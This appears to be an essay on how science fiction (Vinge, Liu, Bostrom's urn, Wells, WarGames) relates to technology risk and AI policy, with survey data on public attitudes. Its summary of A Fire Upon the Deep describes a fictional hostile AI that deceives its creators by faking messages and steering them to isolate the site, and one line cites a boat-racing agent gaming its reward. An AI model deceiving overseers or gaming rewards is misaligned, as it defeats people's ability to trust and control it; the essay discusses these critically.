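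A thousand programs can interact in about half a million pairs, and a million programs in about 500 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but somebody has to know which ones do. So the traders train "programmer-archaeologists", who learn the general layout of the software and search for old tools that nearly fit the task. When the ship runs short of fluid to cool its sleeping passengers, Pham's teacher finds a program that someone wrote for a similar emergency five hundred years earlier. She can't trust such a program without checking it. *Programmer Archaeologist* (Ortiz Zuazaga, 2005) quotes her warning to Pham that many of the old programs are "lies" and all of them are buggy.

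Programmers recognise this world. The reviewer in *A Finite Future* (2011) laughed at the job title because the reviewer's husband searches for other people's scripts before writing his own. The software researcher Alex Groce thinks the novel takes Fred Brooks's essay "No Silver Bullet" (1986) to its limit. Brooks argued that no single invention would make programming ten times more productive within a decade. Groce also mentions Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that went unnoticed for about two years. Vinge told Salon in *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* (1999) that he had imagined a universe in which "very large software problems can't be solved", and that most people probably believe they live in such a universe.

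The Qeng Ho manage surprisingly well with tools they don't fully understand. They expect those tools to be faulty and have built a respected profession around dealing with the faults, but ignorance still harms people. Pham defeats his captors through trapdoors in an old sensor network that they adopted without knowing what was in it. He is also tempted for a long time by their technique for turning people into obsessive slaves, because those slaves might finally master all the accumulated code.

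### Opening the archive

*A Fire Upon the Deep* (Vinge, 1992) begins with a team of archaeologist-programmers from a human civilisation called Straumli Realm. In the Transcend, where superhuman minds can exist, they have found an archive that dropped out of every network five billion years ago. They hope to learn a few secrets and sell the archive's location, and they intend to be careful.

1. They bring their own computers, which they know to be clean, and put off linking the site to any outside network.
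2. The archive comes with translation keys and recipes. The team follows the recipes and builds a local network faster than anything at home.
3. They add more devices, until their own computers are merely front ends for the new ones.
4. A recommendation in the archive leads them to stop supply ships from visiting, as a safety precaution. This is part of the trap.
5. A hostile Power forms in the network. It fakes the camera pictures and the messages from home, and it is only days old when it is ready to spread.

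John Clute (2020), introducing a new edition, calls this "hubristic tampering". That seems a little harsh, since the team took more care than most treasure hunters. Their error was to think of the archive as a library that could do nothing by itself. But a person who follows a recipe step by step is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so the archive could act through the people following its instructions without being alive. The team also took safety advice from the thing they were supposed to be testing, and they could have asked why a five-billion-year-old archive was so easy to use.

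Greed plays some part, though Vinge probably didn't intend it as the moral, since he reminded himself in his working notes on the prologue not to disparage the pursuit of wealth. The two archaeologists who escape blame themselves for something simpler, as the husband tells his wife: "We made a monster, and ran".

### The dark forest

In Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest* (2008), people have powerful transmitters and no idea who is listening. The novel is the sequel to *The Three-Body Problem*, in which the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie answers an alien signal and so brings an invasion fleet towards Earth. In the second book, she gives a young sociologist, Luo Ji, two axioms:

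1. Survival is the primary need of civilisation.
2. Civilisations continually grow and expand, but the total matter in the universe remains constant.

She adds two ideas. A "chain of suspicion" arises because neither of two distant civilisations can be sure that the other is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful, and so on. A "technological explosion" means that a primitive neighbour may overtake you before your next message reaches it. Luo Ji concludes that a civilisation must stay silent and destroy any other it finds. He tests the idea by broadcasting the position of a distant star, and many years later something destroys it.

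The conclusion doesn't follow from the axioms. Let p be the chance that a neighbour will eventually destroy a civilisation that leaves it alone, and q the chance that attacking the neighbour will get the civilisation destroyed, either by survivors or by a third party that sees the attack. A civilisation that cares only about survival should attack if p is greater than q. If p is 5 per cent, it should attack when q is 1 per cent, but not when q is 10 per cent because the target may have hidden colonies. The axioms don't determine p or q. Liu makes p high with the technological explosion, and keeps q close to zero by giving the attackers a weapon that takes few resources to use, is hard to trace and is nearly certain to work.

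The second axiom even counts against the conclusion. Civilisations that expand will soon occupy many stars, and no single strike can then remove them.

The value of p also depends on what everyone believes. If all civilisations accept Luo Ji's reasoning, strangers really are deadly and each is right to be afraid, but if hardly any accept it, strangers are fairly safe and there is little reason to shoot. Either situation can sustain itself, and the argument doesn't settle which one we live in. Earth provides some evidence. Its atmosphere has contained oxygen for around two billion years, and a good enough telescope could detect this sign of life from many light years away. Hunters who feared technological explosions would have had every reason to sterilise the planet long before anyone on it built a radio. Since none has done so, perhaps they are rare or a long way off, in which case the forest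 is not very dangerous.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom describes the danger in general terms by comparing invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

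His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have very varied motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is a lower threshold than the earlier definition of civilisational risk, because a world that lost 15 per cent of its people could recover.

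In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs, *The World Set Free*, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need material that is very hard to make. In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Within a few years any capable student could have destroyed a city, and in a large population some would have done so.

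Bostrom describes three more kinds of vulnerability, and each has a fair match in fiction. A technology may reward whoever strikes first, as in *The Dark Forest* and perhaps in Miller's second war. It may reward millions of people for doing slight damage that adds up, which is roughly how the companies in Stross's *Accelerando* end human control. Or it may carry a hidden risk that even careful, well-coordinated people would accept by mistake, as the Straumli team did.

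Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, where white balls are beneficial and a black ball by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. The balls never change colour, so the metaphor doesn't fit Forster's Machine, Asimov's reactors or the Qeng Ho's software. Each was beneficial when it was invented and became dangerous later, as the people who understood it died.

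### What the urn calculation assumes

A civilisation survives a series of draws only if it survives every one of them. If each draw carries a risk p, the chance of ruin within n draws is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each draw has a 0.5 per cent chance of ruin. The chance of surviving 100 draws is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 0.61, so the risk of ruin is 39 per cent. The risk passes 50 per cent at the 139th draw, reaches 63 per cent after 200, and approaches certainty if the draws never stop.

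The figure of 0.5 per cent is only an illustration, and Bostrom offers no comparable number. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* of existential hazards explains that such numbers are speculative because nobody has observed a human extinction and the risk tends to arise where several poorly understood systems interact. In *Drawing blanks and winning*, Engler and Fischer (2024) still try to measure the risk from Bostrom's urn.

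The shape of the curve also depends on assumptions that are easy to miss. In all three columns below, the risk on the first draw is 0.5 per cent.

| Draws | Every draw carries 0.5% | Risk shrinks by 1% with each draw | Even odds: no black balls, or 1% a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 27% | 32% |
| 200 | 63% | 35% | 43% |
| No limit | 100% | 39% | 50% |

In the middle column, people get slightly better at handling inventions as they go, and the total risk never rises much above 39 per cent. In the last column, nobody knows whether the urn contains any black balls, and each safe draw is slight evidence that it doesn't. The simple model makes doom nearly certain because it assumes that people learn nothing about safety or the urn.

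Bostrom acknowledges that the urn is a crude metaphor and suggests refinements. The balls might have textures that hint at their colour, which would reduce the risk. Elastic might join some of them, so that one discovery pulls out others. He also replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors grabbing for gold, glory and citations, which would probably increase the risk.

Bostrom argues only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the urn contains no black ball. If it does contain one, he thinks a general defence would need much stronger global governance and extremely effective policing. In one version he describes, everybody wears a "freedom tag" that streams sound and video for computers to check. If this cost about $140 a person each year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global output. He stresses that he has not weighed the objections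 to such a system.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts for the sake of argument that the urn of possible inventions contains black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them, but it still denies that worldwide surveillance would help. Vinge's traders would agree, because they have seen many planetary civilisations collapse and count total police surveillance among the usual causes.

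In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to comparing invention to random draws from an urn. Technologies grow out of one another, so researchers could map which ones lead where, much as a good mechanic has a rough mental map of the thousands of car parts that mystify a stranded driver. Ćirković found a model for his map in Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes* (2005), whose heroine explores a database of every technology and the others it requires. With such a map, people could identify the urn's black balls, the dangerous technologies, and avoid developing them.

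The proposal is sensible but has two problems. A map of black balls would help the apocalyptic residual, which is Szilard's dilemma on a larger scale. Experts also misjudge what a technology will do. Before the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, physicists calculated that the bomb would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because one form of lithium, which they had assumed would not contribute to the reaction, did.

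Ćirković's second proposal, which draws on Liu's *The Three-Body Problem*, is to shrink the residual. In the novel, Ye Wenjie turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death and the state sends her to a labour brigade. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism produces a large part of the residual. If so, a surveillance state might create some of the people it was meant to catch. But Ye is only one fictional character, and her chief ally is an American billionaire angry about the destruction of nature. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, developed in a democracy.

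Bostrom also argued against relying on this approach. He estimated that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many destroyers it would take. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. Cutting the number of would-be destroyers from 10,000 to 5,000 helps only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000, and on this assumption the chance of that is about 7.5 per cent.

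### Ignorance, institutions or speed

We can test whether ignorance causes the ruin in these stories by imagining that the characters knew more. In Miller's novel this would change nothing, because the rulers already have the knowledge they need. More physics wouldn't help Liu's civilisations either, because they have no way to make a promise that a stranger could rely on.

Forster's people do get the missing knowledge. Kuno recognises the signs that the Machine is failing and tells his mother, who laughs. He has nobody else to tell, because the only office that takes complaints is the Mending Apparatus, which is responsible for the fault. In *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong* (Kane, 2026), the historian says she is interested in the part most robot stories skip, which is how the machines got so much power and who gave it to them. Forster's narrator refuses to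 blame the Central Committee, which in his view only announced changes that everyone already wanted. That lets the Committee off too lightly, because somebody decided that the Mending Apparatus should handle complaints about itself.

The Straumli team comes closest to dying of plain ignorance. An outside inspector might have asked who had recommended stopping the supply ships, but there was no inspector because the team had kept the site secret in order to sell it.

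Characters understand their technology least in *Roadside Picnic* and *A Deepness in the Sky*. In *Roadside Picnic*, nobody on Earth knows how any of the alien objects work, yet the objects kill individuals and leave civilisation standing. In *A Deepness in the Sky*, no Qeng Ho trader will ever understand the ship he lives in, but the Qeng Ho outlast most of the planets they trade with. Both groups know that they don't understand, so they take precautions. The stalkers who collect the alien objects throw a metal nut ahead of them to test for hazards, and the Qeng Ho read old code before trusting it. When planets fail in *A Deepness in the Sky*, the cause is optimisation rather than ignorance. Centuries of it have left them without any slack, so a small fault spreads before anyone can repair it.

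Speed matters in these stories less often than one might expect. Forster's collapse takes years, Asimov's takes centuries, and Miller's characters have eighteen hundred years to do better. Liu's hunters, however, shoot early because they fear being suddenly overtaken. At the High Lab, the Straumli team's base, who survives depends on speed. Two of the archaeologists work out roughly what is happening with a few days to spare, which gives them time to put some three hundred sleeping children on a cargo ship.

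## Has science fiction influenced the people who build and govern AI?

Leo Szilard, the physicist in Bostrom's main example, had read about atomic bombs in a novel before anyone knew how to make one. People who think science fiction changes history often cite his story, and they now make similar claims about AI because the heads of several AI companies frequently quote novels. Some of these claims are far better supported than others.

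A citation is the weakest evidence that a story influenced someone. Turing named *Erewhon* in his radio talk, which suggests that he knew the book but doesn't show how it affected his thinking. Stronger evidence comes from people who say that a story shaped their motives, such as their reasons for choosing a career, though people remember their motives badly and tend to make them sound more coherent. The best evidence is a dated decision and a record that links it to the story, though the person might have made the same decision without the story.

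### Asking the researchers

Until recently hardly anyone had put the question to AI researchers in a systematic way. McCarty (2022), in *AI & SF?*, a message to an email list for humanities scholars, passed on a complaint by Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard that empirical studies were lacking. The two of them had tried to fill the gap with *What AI researchers read*. They interviewed twenty AI researchers based in the United Kingdom about what they read in their free time, combined the answers with existing evidence, and identified six areas in which literature plays a role:

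- research focus;
- career choice;
- community formation;
- science communication;
- ethical thinking;
- the modelling of sociotechnical futures, which means imagining how a technology and a society might change together.

In *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, Dillon (2022) grants that fiction occasionally anticipates an invention, but she is more interested in how it shapes the way scientific communities form, do research and communicate. Some of these areas could affect an AI system much more than others. A shared love of the Culture novels may help two strangers at a conference become friends without affecting the systems they build. A novel that leads someone to work on one problem and neglect another could matter much more.

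Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard describe their study as a pilot, meant as a foundation for larger ones. Twenty interviews can show that a kind of influence exists, but they are too few to estimate reliably how common it is. Suppose ten of the twenty had chosen their careers partly because of a book. Even if the twenty were a random sample, the true share among all researchers could be from about 27 to 73 per cent. If none of them had changed a technical decision because of a novel, as many as one researcher in seven might still have done so.

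There is also no comparison group. Plenty of children read Asimov and became dentists, and a study of AI researchers won't find them.

Letters and private papers can avoid some of the problems of relying on memory. Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, used the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to trace how literature influenced his life and work. Wiscomb complains that scholars have mostly studied how science fiction portrays AI and neglected what the scientists themselves read. A study limited to science fiction would miss the influence of the other books they read.

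### Szilard's debt to Wells

H. G. Wells wrote *The World Set Free* in 1913. In the novel, scientists release atomic energy, industry adopts it, and atomic bombs destroy the major cities in a world war in 1956. Wells took much of his physics from a popular book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, so the novel brought a scientist's speculation to a wider audience. The Nuclear Museum, an American museum of atomic history, credits the novel with triggering Szilard's fascination with atomic energy.

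Szilard remembered it differently. He read Wells's book in Berlin in 1932, when he was not working in nuclear physics. It made a great impression on him, but he regarded it as fiction and didn't start wondering whether such things could happen. In September 1933, as a refugee in London, he read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed industrial atomic energy as moonshine. He thought about this as he walked around the city, and while crossing a street he realised that an element that gives off two neutrons whenever it absorbs one could keep a reaction going by itself. He said that the book had not been on his mind at the time.

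On 17 March 1934, Szilard sent a few pages of the novel with a letter to Sir Hugo Hirst, the head of Britain's General Electric Company (Szilard, 1934). He recommended the first three paragraphs of one chapter and called the other parts rather boring. He joked that all this was moonshine, but suspected that the writers' forecast of the industrial uses of the new physics might prove more accurate than the scientists'. In July the company turned down a related invention of his, a way of making radioactive material for hospitals, as neither new nor practical.

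Szilard also applied for a patent that spring on the laws of a chain reaction, including the idea of a critical mass. The only way to keep it secret was to assign it to the government, so he assigned it to the British Admiralty. He later said he knew what the invention would mean because he had read Wells. This is the closest the novel comes to causing a decision. Nobody doubts that he assigned the patent, but we know his reason only from recollections he recorded around 1960, after Hiroshima had made Wells seem prophetic. The letter to Hirst shows that Szilard took the novel seriously in 1934, but in it he wrote about industry and didn't mention bombs.

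By December 1938 Szilard had failed to make the process work, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he heard that the German chemist Otto Hahn had split uranium. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that everything Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real to me". On 26 January 1939 he sent a telegram to reinstate the patent, and he began pressing other physicists to keep their results secret.

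The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi had thought of the same reaction independently, and he answered Szilard's worries with "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent and thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that it would happen. Since both men were working from the same physics, perhaps Wells accounts for the difference, but Szilard had reason to fear a German bomb even without having read him. He had spent his last weeks in Berlin with two suitcases packed, and he left by train a day before the Nazis began stopping passengers at the frontier. Wells probably helped him see the consequences sooner, but on Szilard's own account the idea began with Rutherford's speech.

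### *WarGames* and Reagan's directive

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for computer games breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on the weekend of its release. According to MEL Magazine, at a White House meeting on 8 June he described the plot at length, while his listeners tried not to smirk, and asked whether it could really happen. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* reports that he got his answer a week later, which was that the problem was "much worse than you think".

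Both accounts draw on *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan. A third account, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, summarises a talk Kaplan gave there, so all three rely on a single source.

Kaplan identifies an official who connects Reagan's question to later policy, a link that most such anecdotes lack. General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham then became the main author of National Security Decision Directive 145, the computer-security policy that Reagan issued on 17 September 1984 (Kaplan, 2016).

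The timing of government papers fits this account, but the papers don't confirm it. An early draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA cover note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a group to rewrite a 1977 directive on telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after Reagan asked his question. The NSA had prepared a draft that added computers, which the CIA official thought significantly changed the directive's scope. Officials were already arguing about what this meant for the NSA's role. Neither the note nor the draft mentions the film.

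The final version, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), does not mention the film either. It justifies the policy on technical grounds, chiefly that telephone networks and computers were merging and that foreign governments were exploiting both. The omission is weak evidence that the film had no influence, since no official would cite a teenage adventure film in a presidential directive. But the stated reasons are good ones, and they do not depend on Reagan having seen the film.

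Real hackers were also putting pressure on the government. In the summer of 1983, news broke that a group of young people in Milwaukee, the 414s, had been breaking into computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. *Attacks on computers*, a Los Alamos paper, describes several days of congressional hearings about the 414s and others, and six House bills on computer crime. The hearings behind the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) opened on 26 September 1983, so they can't have led to a working group that first met in August, but the break-ins might have. The influence of the break-ins is hard to separate from that of *WarGames*, because the subcommittee began its hearings by showing a few minutes of the film.

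The film probably made a difference by prompting the president to ask a question that specialists had been able to answer for years. The film's writers had consulted one of them, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, who had warned about insecure military computers in 1967. Latham was a former NSA analyst, and the president's curiosity gave a good opportunity to people who wanted the NSA to have a larger role. Without the film, there would probably still have been a directive, but a narrower or later one.

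Kaplan describes the directive as putting the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computers, including private ones. Under the milder released text, the government was to encourage, advise and, where appropriate, assist private companies. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, still objected to giving such a role to an agency that the law barred from spying on Americans, and he got a law passed that overrode the directive.

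### What the builders of AI take from novels

AI so far has no equivalent of Donald Latham. Leaders in the field have cited many stories and sometimes credited one with motivating them, but there are few records of a story changing a decision.

Yudkowsky is the clearest case of someone a science fiction writer motivated to work on AI. He has recalled that as a teenager he read the passage in which Vinge explains why he could not write about a superhuman mind, and knew at once what he would do with his life. He went on to help found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so if he remembers correctly, Vinge helped start a field of research. But the passage is commentary rather than fiction, so it is weaker evidence for the influence of novels than it first appears.

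Vinge had less influence on Kurzweil. Kurzweil published *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in 1990, three years before Vinge's essay on the singularity, and based his forecasts mainly on the falling price of computing. In 2005 he used Vinge's word in the title of a book, but gave it a much more cheerful meaning. Kurzweil traces his own motives to the Tom Swift Jr. adventure books he read as a boy, in which the young inventor always finds an idea that saves the day.

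Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, told *The Economist* that his ideas about the impact of AI came straight from Iain M. Banks, according to a 2026 column by the historian Niall Ferguson in The Free Press. Ferguson thinks nobody can understand the possible effects of AI without reading fiction. His list of required books includes Banks's Culture novels, but he says distant memories of *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* don't count.

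Musk has drawn on Banks's novels, which describe the kind of society he would like to reach. But reading them, as Ferguson demands people do, doesn't help with alignment or ownership, the hard parts of getting there. Banks, a socialist, never explains how a company that sells AI for profit would turn into a society without money whose Minds care about people.

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, named its floating landing platforms after ships in Banks's Culture novels. That is the only decision of Musk's that certainly came from Banks, and it is a small one. In 2016, the year he co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, Musk was calling such implants "neural lace", which is Banks's term. It is unclear whether he borrowed only the name or the goal as well.

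Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses fiction more carefully. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) warns that a "sci-fi" tone makes people take claims about AI less seriously. Yet near the end he cites Banks's *The Player of Games*, whose hero beats the emperor at the game that decides who rules. Amodei takes this as a sign that decent values can win even in a contest designed for ruthless people. He doesn't mention the blackmail and espionage behind the victory, and a reader who remembers them could just as easily conclude that the decent side won by cheating.

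Amodei opens a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. An astronomer who may meet aliens says that if she could ask them only one question, she would ask how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. The essay's argument doesn't depend on this scene. Both essays show how Amodei explains himself to the public, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic has trained or withheld a model because of Banks or Sagan.

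OpenAI provides a better example of a decision that science fiction may have influenced. In May 2024, Sam Altman introduced a new version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, and he referred to the film *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system. *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) asks why he did so. Scarlett Johansson, who plays the operating system, said that Altman had earlier asked her to be a voice for ChatGPT and that she had refused. OpenAI denied imitating her, but withdrew the voice that people thought sounded like hers. The film very likely influenced Altman's invitation to Johansson. It shaped how the company presented a product, but there is no sign that it changed the underlying technology.

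### Officials and the narratives they use

In the months before he signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, President Biden also watched a film at Camp David, the latest *Mission: Impossible* at the time, whose villain is a rogue AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. But Biden had already been asking scientists about AI for months, and nobody has described an official looking into a question about the plot, as Latham did. Vice President J. D. Vance has said that he read the scenario *AI 2027*, but that isn't evidence that it influenced a decision.

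Academics who study AI policy usually look for something broader than a single film. They use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared picture of the future that institutions adopt and act on. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three such pictures, taking one text for each:

- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem*, for people who expect AI to threaten human survival;
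- the investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, for people who want to speed it up;
- the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, for critics who concentrate on harms such as surveillance and bias.

They asked four questions of each text: what future it describes, who wins and loses, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much choice people have. The answers match the policies each group wants. People who expect extinction call for strict limits and an international "off switch", while Andreessen treats regulation as an enemy. He also associates cautious people with outdated fears of Frankenstein and the Terminator. Opponents can therefore use a famous story to dismiss a warning.

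Oldenburg and Papyshev believe that such pictures narrow the choices that governments consider. Their method can't show this, since they read three manifestos and no records of government decisions. Two studies they cite offer more direct evidence. One examined 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act and found that groups framed their concerns in different and often conflicting ways. The other compared policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four described AI as inevitable and disruptive. These studies show how officials and lobbyists talk, but a government might describe AI as inevitable because it believes this, or because it has already decided to spend the money and needs a reason.

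To show that a narrative changed a policy, a researcher would need drafts with dates, and somebody who can say who added what. The CIA's note on the 1983 draft is worth more for this purpose than a shelf of manifestos, and governments take decades to release such papers. (The CIA released this one in 2007.)

### The charge that AI risk is only fiction

For some critics the trouble lies in how the industry reads. Teresa Heffernan, a literary scholar, makes the most sweeping case. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that the claim that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity grew out of literal readings of novels. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

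1. Butler was joking. The people of Erewhon wrangle for years over whether to spare a washerwoman's mangle, and in a later preface Butler described the debate about machines as an example of "specious misuse of analogy".
2. Turing took the joke as a forecast. He cited *Erewhon* in 1950 and again in 1951, and Good then recommended taking science fiction seriously.
3. Small groups of enthusiasts for human enhancement kept the idea alive. One of them, the Extropy Institute, had about 300 members in 1994.
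4. Rich donors later paid for university institutes, which made the idea respectable.
5. Fear of rogue machines now lets the industry avoid thinking about the damage it does to society and the environment.

The citations are real and the history of the institutes is broadly right, but the claim that the fiction cited caused the ideas is less well supported. In his 1951 talk, Turing gives his reasons before he mentions Butler's *Erewhon*, and they don't depend on it. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't come from Butler, and he makes it before his remark about science fiction.

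Researchers have also influenced science fiction. Heffernan notes that Stanley Kubrick consulted computer scientists while making *2001*, and that the film then shaped research. Kubrick's consultants included the mathematician Good, so any fear of HAL that viewers took from the film came partly from him.

The fifth step is a claim about unconscious motives, which is very hard to test. Someone can worry about both a data centre's water supply and a machine that resists shutdown. Even proof that one worry is displaced would not show that the danger is imaginary.

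Jill Lepore also complains about careless reading. In her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), she describes a fantasy of corporate-owned machines replacing elected government, which she traces back to the fiction of the 1860s. She told Kane that science fiction nearly always presents this arrangement as a nightmare, and that the people now building it have read the stories badly. She credits Ted Chiang with seeing why. In a 2017 essay, Chiang discussed Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thought the machine behaved like a technology company, which also pursues growth and ignores the harm to everyone else. In his view, executives imagine that a superintelligence would be ruthless because that is the behaviour they know.

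Chiang's observation is shrewd, but people can use it to support the fear as well as to mock it. If companies run by ordinary people already do harm by pursuing one narrow goal, a more capable system with a narrow goal is worth worrying about.

Finn runs a centre at Arizona State University that promotes the use of fiction in thinking about the future. He objects that AI leaders treat *The Terminator* and *Her* as things to aspire to. He also sees a contradiction in their claims that AI is terribly dangerous and that they must build it as fast as possible. In his view, they make human choices look inevitable. This criticism would hold whether or not superintelligence is possible, since a company can choose to slow down in either case.

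In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) accepts that writers such as Asimov and Gibson have inspired generations of engineers, but he denies that their work can supply valid forecasts, because it is drama for popular consumption. He also thinks that popular stories make certain concepts attractive whether or not they are sound, and crowd out the alternatives. If he is right, researchers who grew up on different books should favour different problems, which a larger version of Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's study could test. Grba is less careful with the singularity, which he defines only in Kurzweil's optimistic sense.

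The usual reply to these critics is that an idea's origin doesn't refute it. Wells's atomic bombs were fiction in 1914. Rutherford, who knew far more physics than Wells, had a sensible case against atomic energy but was wrong. It would have been a mistake to reject Szilard's patent because he read novels.

This reply only answers one bad objection to an idea, and doesn't show that the idea is true. In the same book as his successful prediction, Wells also imagined that atomic bombs would go on exploding continually, and that the war would end with a conference in the Alps setting up a world government. Physics and politics separated the successful prediction from the other two, and people had to work those out independently of the novel.

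Where people got an idea also affects how strongly their agreement supports it. Suppose a researcher is twice as likely to worry about a danger if it is real as if it isn't. If ten researchers reach that worry separately, their agreement multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 2 to the power of 10, or about a thousand. If all ten got it from one novelist, who was no better a judge than any of them, the odds only double. The open letters about AI that hundreds of experts have signed fall somewhere between these cases, and nobody knows where, because nobody has asked the signatories what they read as teenagers. Evidence that doesn't depend on what people have read helps more than another signature does. One example is the program that circled a lagoon for points in OpenAI's boat-racing game, since it had no exposure to fiction.

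## Does science fiction change what the public thinks about AI risk?

Social scientists have studied the public more often than they have studied the experts, asking people which films they watch and how they feel about AI. A correlation between the two answers is weak evidence that films change attitudes, because people choose what they watch. Someone who is afraid of machines may seek out *The Terminator* or avoid it, and whatever draws people to science fiction may also affect how they feel about AI.

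Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* claims that entertainment "strongly shapes" how people see AI and cites a study of public opinion, but an opinion survey can't establish that on its own. Suppose that films have no effect, and that 40 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women fear AI whatever they watch. In a sample of 100 men and 100 women, 60 of the men and 30 of the women watch a lot of science fiction. Of these 90 heavy viewers, 24 men and 18 women fear AI, which is 47 per cent. Among the other 110 people, 58 fear AI, or 53 per cent. A pollster would find that heavy viewers are less likely to fear AI and might conclude that the films reassure people. Adjusting for sex would remove this mistake, but researchers can only adjust for things they have measured.

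Comparing people who have seen AI films with people who haven't would miss any influence that has reached both groups. In a 2016 CBS News poll, only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. People who haven't seen them can still pick up the plots from jokes and news pictures. A student in Budapest, quoted in *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

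### What the surveys found

In *Scary Robots* (2019), the best-known survey of AI stories, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal put eight statements about AI to an online panel of 1,078 people and weighted the answers to match the UK population. They drew the statements from their analysis of English-language stories, which they sorted into four hopes and four matching fears. The 85 per cent of people who had heard of AI said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation. They then rated their feelings about it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely it was to come true on a similar scale. The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concerned, and 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

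| What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do more everyday tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Make us over-reliant and replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
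| Make us prefer its company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Cave and colleagues call the fourth idea "Uprising", but the statement doesn't mention a rebellion or any harm to people. Someone could have met it in a news report about a chess program. It worried 45 per cent of respondents, slightly fewer than the two ideas about machines replacing human work and company. (The researchers admit that they accidentally let those two overlap, since both mention relationships.)

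Only 14 respondents to Cave and colleagues' survey brought up fiction themselves, and two of those cited *The Terminator*. Of the 622 people who answered a question asking them to describe AI to a friend, a quarter mentioned robots. Richer and better-educated respondents were more likely to have heard of the "Uprising" idea (47 per cent against 39). This surprised the researchers because British tabloids often illustrate AI news with the Terminator's face.

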